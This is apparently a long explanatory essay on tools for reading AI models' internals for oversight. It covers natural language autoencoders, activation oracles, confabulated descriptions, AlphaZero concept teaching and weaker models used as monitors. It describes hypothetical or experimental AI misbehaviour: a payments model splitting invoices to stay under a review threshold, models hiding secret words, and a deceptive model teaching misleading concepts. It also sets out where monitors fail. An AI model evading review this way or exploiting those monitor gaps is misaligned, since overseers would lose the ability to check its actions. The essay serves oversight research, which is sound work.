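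The tests used real conversations between people and a chatbot, 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Google's Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote true accounts of each conversation's topic and type, and of what the user and the assistant did. For each account, it also wrote up to eight false versions with one fact changed and up to eight with two changed, always to something absent from the conversation. A judging model tended to favour whichever account came first, so it had to prefer the true account to each false version in both orders.

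Identification went well. For Qwen, most readers of the descriptions or activations had gains of 58 to 74 per cent. The gains for Qwen on discrimination were much lower.

| Reader | What it read | Gain on near misses | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | Transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge | NLA description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own rebuilding model | NLA description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
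| Linear probe | Activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The gains of 2.0 and 4.9 per cent could easily be zero, so the rebuilding model and the probe had relied mostly on recognising the original wording. The judge still gained from the descriptions after rewording, but the gain is small. Before rewording, its plausible range was about 5 to 19 per cent. With Gemma's descriptions, the judge gained about 25 per cent. When Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the description and the true account, the judge found the right account almost every time, so it had not simply ignored what it read.

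A private code between the two halves of the NLA does not explain the weak results. Gemma's rebuilding model did as well with Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. With Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's own model did 12 points better than Qwen's on the original wording but worse after rewording, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal.

The translator may not be the only reason the detail was missing. Each description came from a single activation near the end of a conversation, and that activation may have held little information about the word "vegetarian". The probe's poor result fits that explanation. The transcript judge's task was also easier than the table suggests, because the filter had removed near misses that a judge with the transcript could not reject. Still, an overseer who relied on one description would lack the detail, whether it was missing from the activation or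 the translator left it out.

### A cause that the transcript does not show

An overseer can settle some questions by reading the transcript. Denamganaï therefore ran a second experiment on a question that can't be settled that way: whether a hint caused a model's answer.

The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. Suppose a model answers B when given no hint, but switches to D when a note says that a Stanford professor favours D. The note changed its answer. In a matching control case, the note says that the professor favours B, and the model answers B as it would have anyway. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the letter it recommends. Readers don't see the earlier run without a hint, which is the only evidence of which answer the hint caused.

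Testing whether a hint changes a model's answer gives the experimenter a true label without having to ask the model or trust a translation. But hints that change an answer usually point to a wrong option, so a reader who knows the subject can often guess the label correctly without learning anything about the model. Denamganaï removed this shortcut by also scoring cases in which every hint was wrong.

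A linear probe found information about the hint's influence in the activations. Given one case of each kind, it ranked them correctly 72 or 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 or 87 per cent for Gemma, depending on the set of questions. On the Qwen questions that best excluded the shortcut, it reached 84 per cent, but so few cases remained that the true figure could be anywhere from 67 to 96 per cent. Readers of the NLA's descriptions gained no more than 8 per cent on any set. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Text from the logit lens and an activation oracle did no better.

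Using a different Qwen model, Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal a hint's influence. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe results count against that as a general explanation, because in that experiment the activations contained the information and the descriptions left it out.

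These experiments are small, covering two modest models with one NLA each. All the descriptions in the hint test came from just before the answer, and an auditor who read descriptions at many tokens might have found the hint. The oracle answered only one general request, "Describe this text", at a layer it was not trained on, so the results show little about how it would handle a more specific question. Language models also stood in for human readers throughout. Even so, if an NLA misses a professor's hint in a one-letter answer, there is little reason to trust it on subtler motives.

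### Invented details

Descriptions can also contain false statements, which researchers call confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the claims about ordinary texts in descriptions from an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. For a text about Korean historical records, the description had the right subject but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

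That case is typical. Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Suppose half of all claims are true, and 60 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones reappear nearby. A claim that reappears then has a 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75 per cent chance of being true. Repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and the NLA can make the same mistake on each.

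An auditor can also test a claim by deleting it from the description and seeing how much worse the rebuilding model's reconstruction becomes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

Oracles also confabulate, and their made-up answers can be harder to recognise because the auditor's question suggests what a good answer would look like. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently made up a story about users choosing a memorable brand name.

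Researchers disagree about what these errors mean for claims nobody can check. Blank and colleagues, whose work Denamganaï discusses, found that the surrounding text contradicted something in nearly every NLA description they tested. They concluded that if the checkable claims are largely false, the uncheckable ones deserve little confidence. Denamganaï points out that a description with several false claims can still help a reader if the claims that rule out the alternatives are true. Both points are reasonable, so an auditor can use an unreliable description as a lead to investigate but should not quote its individual sentences as findings.

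### A reader that stops reporting one word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training a new activation oracle on a model can make the oracle worse at reading that model. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something might train such an oracle, expecting a specialist to read it better.

They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it could hint at but not say. They then compared three kinds of oracle. The results below are for models trained only on the game that gave helpful clues.

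| The oracle had trained on activations from | It named the exact word | Its answer was at least close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

An oracle trained on the "leaf" model therefore became bad at finding "leaf", though it could often still find other words in other models. A linear probe could find the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answers. This is possibly because traces of "leaf" were present throughout the oracle's training, whatever the question, so it learned to ignore them.

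All the oracles did worse, and the differences were smaller, with models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. The experiment covers just five words and one base model, but it shows a failure that a general test of the oracle would miss. An auditor could plant "moon", "ship" and "snow" in other models, see the "leaf" oracle find most of them, and wrongly conclude that it would also find "leaf".

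### Whether a translator survives an update

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further to change its style or add a skill. Making a new translator after every change would be expensive, and the results on oracles suggest the new one might not be better than the old one.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether an NLA still works after the model it was made for is fine-tuned. They applied NLAs made for four open models, the largest with 70 billion weights, to fine-tuned versions of those models, including 20 versions of each that hid a secret word. Light fine-tuning made reconstruction noticeably worse only for the largest model.

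Reconstruction alone cannot show that the descriptions are still right, but Blasi Núñez and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same prompt, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the NLA describe the difference. For most of the models, the descriptions included the secret word. Some of the best evidence came from tokens before the user's message, so an auditor would not need to find a question that elicited the word. On models that had learned to give harmful advice, the NLA did better than a method that used only their outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

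An NLA trains on single activations, so it was unclear whether it could describe a difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions of the result named the expected word, here "queen", in 80 to 87 per cent of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

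shift = average squared change in the activations / their usual spread in the original model

A shift of 0 means that fine-tuning left the activations unchanged, and a shift of 1 means that it changed them about as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would. Anyone with the activations of both versions can calculate the shift without a translator, so it is an easy way to decide which updates need a full retest. A small shift does not prove safety, since a dangerous change might affect only a few prompts.

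### Attempts to make the descriptions more accurate

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested four changes to NLA training: reading activations from 28 layers instead of one, drawing on activations from earlier tokens, training on averages over long stretches of text, and rewarding true claims while penalising false ones.

Reading more layers helped because models store some information in layers that the standard NLA does not read. Six of the secret words, including "snow" and "flag", showed up more reliably in early layers than in the layer the standard NLA was trained on.

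The reward for true claims was harder to get right. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. The standard version had said that one text promoted a Korean language club at a named university, getting several details wrong, while the new version called it an announcement "involving Korean language or cultural participation". They then used the reward only in a final stage about a tenth as long as the main training. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate with little extra vagueness, but the NLA became less likely to detect concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

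The final version combined this short stage with the extra layers and earlier tokens. It did better than the standard NLA on most tests, but not on the hint test or on guessing the age of a blog's author.

The reward for accuracy has the same weakness as the training in the vault. The judging model checked claims against the text and its likely continuations, but did not score claims about the model's inner state, which it could not check. Bazzani and Mossing's NLA may have become more accurate in general, or only on claims a judge could check.

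### A checklist for auditors

Suppose a model schedules a company's payments, and staff review every payment above £10,000. The model splits a £30,000 invoice into four payments of £7,500. Its reasoning text gives the supplier's cash flow as the reason, but an NLA's description of its activations includes "staying under the review limit". An auditor can run five checks on the translator before reporting that the model is avoiding review.

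1. Try the translator on cases with known answers. The auditor runs 200 invoices with the review limit in the instructions and again without it. If a split disappears when the limit does, the limit caused it, whatever the reasoning text says. The auditor then checks whether the descriptions mention the limit in those cases and leave it out in the others. The set has to include cases where someone reading only the transcript would guess wrong, because a translator that merely repeats the obvious guess would pass all the rest.

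2. Use near misses as the alternatives. A reader who can tell "avoiding review" from "writing a poem" has shown very little. They should have to choose between avoiding review, avoiding a bank fee on large transfers, and spreading the cost over several months. The auditor repeats the test with descriptions from other invoices to find the floor, and rewords the true account to make sure that the reader isn't recognising its style. If the floor is 0.55 and the score is 0.73, the gain is 0.18 / 0.45 = 0.40.

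3. Bring in an independent reader. Someone who does not know what the auditor suspects should read the descriptions first. A second translator with different training should then describe the same activations. If the auditor uses oracles, at least one should never have trained on the suspect model, in case a specialist has learned to ignore the very thing they are looking for. Agreement is worth less if both translators start from the same base model.

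4. Intervene. The auditor changes "under the review limit" to "no review limit" in the description and steers the model with the difference, as Anthropic's researchers did with "reward" and "penalty". If the model now pays the invoice in one go, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the description has captured something the model uses. A failed intervention is harder to interpret. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removed fifteen internal features that tracked people's names from GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019, and it still chose the right name in 98 per cent of tests. Some of the features also lost much of their effect on the answer when the prompts changed, even though they continued to respond to the names. The auditor should therefore repeat a successful intervention on invoices with different wording.

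5. Retest after every update to the monitored model or the translator. The auditor keeps part of the test set away from anyone who trains either one, and runs the same cases each time. If the gain on near misses falls from 0.40 to 0.15, the earlier validation no longer applies, even if reconstruction is as good as ever.

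## Finding concepts people lack, and teaching them

The checks in the invoice audit depend on there being a correct English description for the auditor to find. Any accountant knows what "staying under the review limit" means, whether or not it is true of the payments model. The model that predicts pump failures from sound recordings is a harder case, because no English phrase divides the recordings the way the model does, so the engineers would have to learn the concept itself. How much overseers should prepare for such cases depends on how often capable models form concepts that people lack, and how well people can learn them.

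### Whether a concept can be beyond translation

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word might instead mean "attached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could choose a translation that fits any of these meanings. Quine concluded that rival dictionaries can fit everything the speakers do, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

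This matters less to an auditor than it may seem, because Quine's rival dictionaries yield the same predictions about what the speakers will do. The altered translator in the council example, which swaps "approve" and "refuse", yields false predictions about the model's decisions, so checking it against those decisions would reveal the swap.

Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) takes up the opposite worry, that a language might have no translation into ours. If some beings had concepts wholly unlike ours, their sentences would be mostly true but impossible to translate. Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of this. We understand what it means for a foreign sentence to be true through cases like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence. Without any translation, we could not say what it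 means for these beings' sentences to be true, and we would have little reason to think they had a language at all.

Davidson also thought that partial failures make sense only against a background of agreement. An interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things before he can identify any particular disagreement. Even then, it may be unclear whether the speakers have a different concept or a different belief about a familiar one.

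None of this rules out a model that has mostly familiar concepts and a few hundred strange ones. The engineers share nearly all of the pump model's concepts, and can say exactly which recordings its strange distinction applies to. Davidson's argument also doesn't account for limits on time or memory. A 40,000-word description of the distinction might count as a translation, but nobody could keep it in mind while listening to a pump.

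Thomas Nagel raised a stronger objection to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). People whose mental age stays at nine can never understand general relativity. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing they couldn't understand, they would be wrong, and other adults who use it may be wrong for the same reason. Nagel's example makes it plausible that some concepts are permanently unlearnable for people, but an overseer can't use it to determine whether any current model has one.

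### Whether capable learners end up with the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the structure of the world will lead very different learners to some of the same concepts, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) proves a version of this claim.

Suppose a hall contains a hundred slightly inaccurate thermometers. One person reads half of them and a second person reads the rest. Either half is enough to work out the temperature. An alien model explains the same readings with quantities of its own, and these quantities account for everything the two halves have in common. In symbols, if A and B are the two halves, T is the temperature and M is the alien's set of quantities, then

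T = f(A) = g(B)

P(A, B | M) = P(A | M) P(B | M)

The second line means that A and B are independent once M is fixed. Both halves still give the same temperature, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So M must determine T, which means someone could calculate the temperature from the alien's quantities, however strange they are.

The proof depends on two conditions that may fail where overseers most need it. Each half of the evidence has to be enough to identify the concept, and it would not be if the concept depended on many small cues at once. The two models also have to make the same predictions. The pump model predicts failures better than the engineers do, so its concepts may not be present in theirs.

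Experiments also give some support to convergence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave photographs to image models and the captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the image models more closely. However, the best score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues were unsure whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

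In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a converter between two models' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. They did this without using any text's embeddings from both models. The converted embeddings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. This would hardly be possible unless the two models organised texts in much the same way.

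But these models learned from photographs and text that people produced, so they may have picked up human concepts from the data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself, is a better test. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal states and human chess concepts. This is the best evidence for convergence, because the overlap cannot come from imitation. But searching for human concepts can't reveal any others AlphaZero may have.

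Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow while models were catching up with people, but argue that a system that surpasses people must do something people do not yet know how to do. Their main example is move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, and Hewitt and colleagues think people still do not understand the general idea behind it.

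They also point to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny changes that alter a model's answer for no reason a person can see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs slightly so that an image classifier would, for example, label as a cat what people still saw as a dog. They labelled each photograph with the classifier's answer and trained a new classifier on these photographs alone. Most of the labels look wrong to a person, yet the new classifier got more than 60 per cent of ordinary photographs right, where guessing among the ten categories would get 10 per cent. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to recognise cats and that people do not notice.

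The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that whether an AI does so depends on the subject. A better learner has little reason to replace the concept of a dog, since the features people use may be the best way to tell which animals are dogs. In physics, people have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' concepts, and a more capable learner would probably continue the process. Learners also invent concepts for particular tasks, as chess players did with the pawn. The cat experiment fits poorly with the claim about dogs, but the overall pattern is plausible. An overseer should expect more trouble with a model that designs materials than with one that sorts photographs of pets.

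The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed on this. UK AISI lists internal representations that people can interpret among the features of today's systems that may not last. Taylor would like researchers to measure whether concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether such changes make it harder to train tools for reading a model's internals. Researchers could start by training a probe on an early checkpoint and seeing how quickly it fails on later ones. A failing probe would show that the model's representations had changed, but people might still be able to understand the new ones.

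### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

Researchers who don't know what they are looking for cannot train a linear probe, so they often use a sparse autoencoder. It tries to rebuild each activation from a small number of building blocks, called features, which it chooses from a collection of thousands or millions. Its training minimises

loss = |h − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where h is the activation, dᵢ is the list of numbers for feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (never less than zero), and λ sets the price of using features. The lists have a fixed length, so the autoencoder cannot avoid the price by making them longer.

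Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and there are three features, whose lists are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly from 3 of the first and 4 of the second, with a penalty of 7λ. Using 5 of the third gives the same result with a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a combination of numbers common enough to get its own feature corresponds to something the model treats as one thing.

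Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. With so many features, another model usually has to write the labels. A second model then tries to predict from the label alone which new texts will activate the feature.

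If no label predicts well, the feature might be a concept that people lack. The labelling model may instead have missed a simple pattern, or the autoencoder may have split one familiar concept into fragments or merged parts of several. Which features an autoencoder learns also depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only about 30 per cent of features matched between large autoencoders trained on the same Llama model from different random starting points.

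A good label is not conclusive either, because researchers have obtained features with similar labelling scores from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. An unlabelled feature therefore deserves attention if it turns up in several separately trained autoencoders and changing it changes what the model does. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025) treats checking that a concept influences behaviour as a separate step before any attempt to translate it.

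People may also be able to describe a distinction that they have never noticed. Ophthalmologists cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but image models can. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) studied which parts of the photographs influenced such a model and drew up 14 guesses about the difference. Five held up on new photographs, including longer and more branching blood vessels in men. They then taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been doing no better than chance and became much more accurate. Words the ophthalmologists already knew were enough to describe the model's distinction, or at least a useful part of it.

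### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to teach people a machine's concepts. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For any position, the search records the line AlphaZero preferred and others it considered and rejected.

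Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains the preference and that a list of numbers, v, can represent it. They looked for the v with the smallest total size, Σ|vᵢ|, that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activation t moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the activation at the same point in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers position by position and adding the products. So the concept must be at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something, the inequality reverses. Keeping the total size small leaves most of the numbers at zero, which removes irrelevant information.

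The researchers chose starting positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so the difference between them probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

This produced many candidates, and most were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the relevant positions. They trained this student on some of these positions and then tested it on new ones. It improved much more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

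The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers kept a concept only if they could rebuild its list of numbers more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of every 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both filters.

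The novelty filter tests only indirectly whether a concept is new to people. It shows that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both, but it can't rule out that a player has already had the idea.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles, then each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, without being told what the puzzles had in common. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

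| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but the larger error makes that less certain.

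In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough that White could give up its queen several moves later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". His score on puzzles involving that concept rose from none out of four to two out of four.

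Teaching failed for another concept, which involved gaining space while accepting a loss of material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected the correct move in a later puzzle because the opponent's rook could defend the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there and kept advancing its pawn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose a different one. They may have learned the idea but trusted their own principles more.

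The improvement may have other causes. The puzzles after the lesson may have been easier, since puzzles were assigned at random to come before or after it. The players may also have learned only that the answers would be surprising. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with champions, who look for surprising moves anyway. A control group could have tested this explanation by studying AlphaZero's lines for unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. The researchers made that comparison for the student network but not for the human players.

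Even so, the study is good evidence that people can partly learn some machine concepts from a few examples, without a definition. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's concepts, because the filters kept only those that another network could learn easily. They would have removed any concept that was useful but hard to teach, so no grandmaster would have seen it.

### Giving a concept a new word

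The grandmasters learned patterns that had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people and models need new words, or neologisms, for such concepts. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may also work, but ask the reader to imagine life without the word "house". People would have to repeat a long description each time, and they could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

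A new word also discourages people from assuming too much. In 2017, OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a review was positive, and called it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded readers that the unit might differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody had yet worked out.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of adding new words to Gemma-3-4B, a small language model from Google. They gave the model a list of numbers for one new word and adjusted only that list during training. They used 2,100 training examples for each word. Each example had a question followed by "Give me a [new word] answer", and then two answers. One had the desired property, such as flattering the user, and the other was the model's usual answer. Training made the first kind more likely.

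The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant, although it had never seen a definition. For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, one description was "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question". To test a definition, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured

share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

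where the training score is the average for the example answers. At 100 per cent, the prompt has as much effect as the examples would suggest.

| Property of the answers | The new word | The model's long definition | Its best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
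| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| A refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Most of the long definitions worked nearly as well as the words themselves. The definition for frequent use of "like" did much worse, so a model can learn to use a word and still explain it badly.

An early result shows what this test can miss. Hewitt and colleagues had trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked for synonyms. One was "lack", which they took for a mistake. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65 per cent of the way to the example answers' average of 1.2. The word also worked on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms.

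"Lack" passes the test, but someone reading it in an audit report would not know that it meant "brief". The test shows whether a definition works on a model, but an overseer needs to know whether people can understand it. To check this, the auditor could give people the definition and ask them to pick, from several similar answers, the one that the new word produced.

The seven properties in the table are also ones people already have words for. Scoring the definitions required this, but it leaves open whether a model could define a concept that people lack. The closest case was a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would be more likely to give. The word had some success in controlling that property, while examples in the prompt failed to control it in general. Hewitt says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has yet worked out when models can explain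 what they learned, and that they may do worse when the property depends less on particular words.

### Learning from a model that teaches

Grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero about a line they didn't understand. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, which would show them why their plan fails. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model keep track of what a person already understands and teach them about itself through conversation. The measure of success would be what the person has learned.

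A model that teaches well could choose examples slightly too hard for the learner to manage alone, the level at which the educational psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought teaching worked best. But a deceptive model could teach a harmless version of a concept, and the student would still do well on any test the model set. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may deceive. An auditor could still use it to learn faster, as long as the final test was drawn from the monitored model's recorded behaviour rather than set by the teacher.

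Mathematical proofs found by AI raise a similar question about what people have learned. If a model proves a hard theorem and experts work out a simpler proof within days, they are almost certainly able to understand the central ideas.

People could publish an AI model's proof under their own names without understanding it. A computer can check each step whether or not the authors follow the argument, so a correct paper is poor evidence that anyone has learned the ideas. Asking the authors to explain the proof and apply its method to a new problem would be a better test.

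Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A proof sets out every step in terms that mathematicians already share, while the pump model only sorts recordings into two groups. A simpler proof may also reach the result by a human method instead of the model's. Its readers would then understand why the result is true but not how the model found it, which overseers often want to know.

### Whether using a concept is enough to audit with it

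Suppose the engineers have listened to several hundred sorted pump recordings and believe they can now hear what separates the two groups. An auditor gives them 200 new recordings, and they agree with the model on 177 of them, or 88.5 per cent. But they did not need the new concept for many of the recordings, so the auditor has other engineers, who had no lessons, sort the same recordings by "slight grinding".

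| Recordings | Number | Trained engineers agree with the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Slight grinding" gives the model's answer | 150 | 146 (97%) |
| "Slight grinding" gives the opposite answer | 50 | 31 (62%) |

The engineers' score of 62 per cent on the 50 recordings that require the new concept is not clearly better than chance. They may have learned mostly to recognise grinding. To be useful in an audit, they would have to do much better on these 50, because the old phrase was good enough for the others.

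Even if the engineers sorted every recording as the model does, they would not know from this what the concept is about. The company may have installed an older kind of microphone at the sites where it also neglected maintenance. The model's division would then predict failures well, and the engineers might have learned to hear a faint hum from the microphone. They could still miss that the division would stop predicting failures once someone replaced the microphones. To check whether the division depends on the microphone, they would have to record the same pump with both kinds and see whether its group changes.

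The grandmasters had the same limitation to a lesser degree. They could judge whether AlphaZero's plan was good, because chess has clear rules and they could analyse the position. But they had no independent way to confirm that the idea they had formed was the one AlphaZero used, and a grandmaster who found the same move for a different reason would have received the same score.

An auditor who has learned a concept also has to convince people who have not. The engineers cannot give the board a definition, but they can give a second team the recordings they learned from. If that team learns the concept separately and judges the 50 difficult recordings the same way, the board has some reason to believe both teams hear something real. The board still needs the microphone test to know whether what they hear is related to the pumps.

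## Putting a weaker model between the system and the people

Training a second team to detect what the first team detects takes months, and a busy AI system produces far more evidence than any team can study. Overseers therefore often use an intermediary model, a weaker or more trusted model that reads the monitored model and reports to people.

Suppose a railway company has a very capable new model decide which stretches of track its crews inspect each week. The model writes 400 pages of reasoning a week, much of it in shorthand, and the safety manager has an hour to read. An older model, which the company has tested for years, reads the 400 pages and writes one page for the manager. In a longer chain, an activation reader might first describe the new model's internal states in English, the older model might summarise those descriptions, and a third model might decide which summaries the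 manager needs to see.

Many developers use another leading model to read what a new model writes. An older, weaker model is less able to deceive people, and they have had longer to learn its faults, but it may not understand the new model's writing.

### Why a weaker reader may or may not be good enough

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never finish a hard sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports a similar result for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The model could solve only 21 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, but it detected errors in stronger models' reasoning about such problems with a balanced accuracy of 79 to 87 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on good and bad cases, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On graduate-level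 science questions, Phi-3-Mini did little better than guessing. A reader can check a mathematical solution step by step, but an answer about a chemical reaction may depend on a fact the reader never learned.

Related models also represent text in similar ways, which is why a small model can sometimes read a larger one's activations well.

The railway's older model could fail in three main ways. It may lack a concept that the new model uses and report the nearest phrase it has, such as "worn rails" for a pattern of vibration that nobody has named. It may also fill a gap with plausible text, for example by giving heavy traffic as the reason for an inspection when the 400 pages give no reason. Finally, it may share the new model's errors. If both learned from an outdated manual that a certain rail clip never cracks, the older model will not flag a schedule that leaves those clips out.

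More capable models can also be harder for weaker models to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* gave two small models the opening parts of 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 stronger models and had them finish the problems. Text from the more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its text was the second least helpful. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, as it was the third most accurate and its text helped the most.

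### What an intermediary can and cannot add

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Let S be what the new model did, T the text that the intermediary reads, and R its report. If the report depends on S only through T, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; T)

where I is the information that the second item carries about the first. The report can preserve what the text reveals about the system, or lose some of it, but it cannot reveal more.

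Suppose the manager wants to know whether cost was the reason for skipping a tunnel, and yes and no are equally likely. Each reader in a chain sees only the previous reader's answer and passes on the opposite answer 10 per cent of the time.

| Readers the answer has passed through | Correct | Information left, of one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.20 |

The answer is still right three times out of four, but four-fifths of the information has been lost. A fourth reader could not recover it without going back to the 400 pages.

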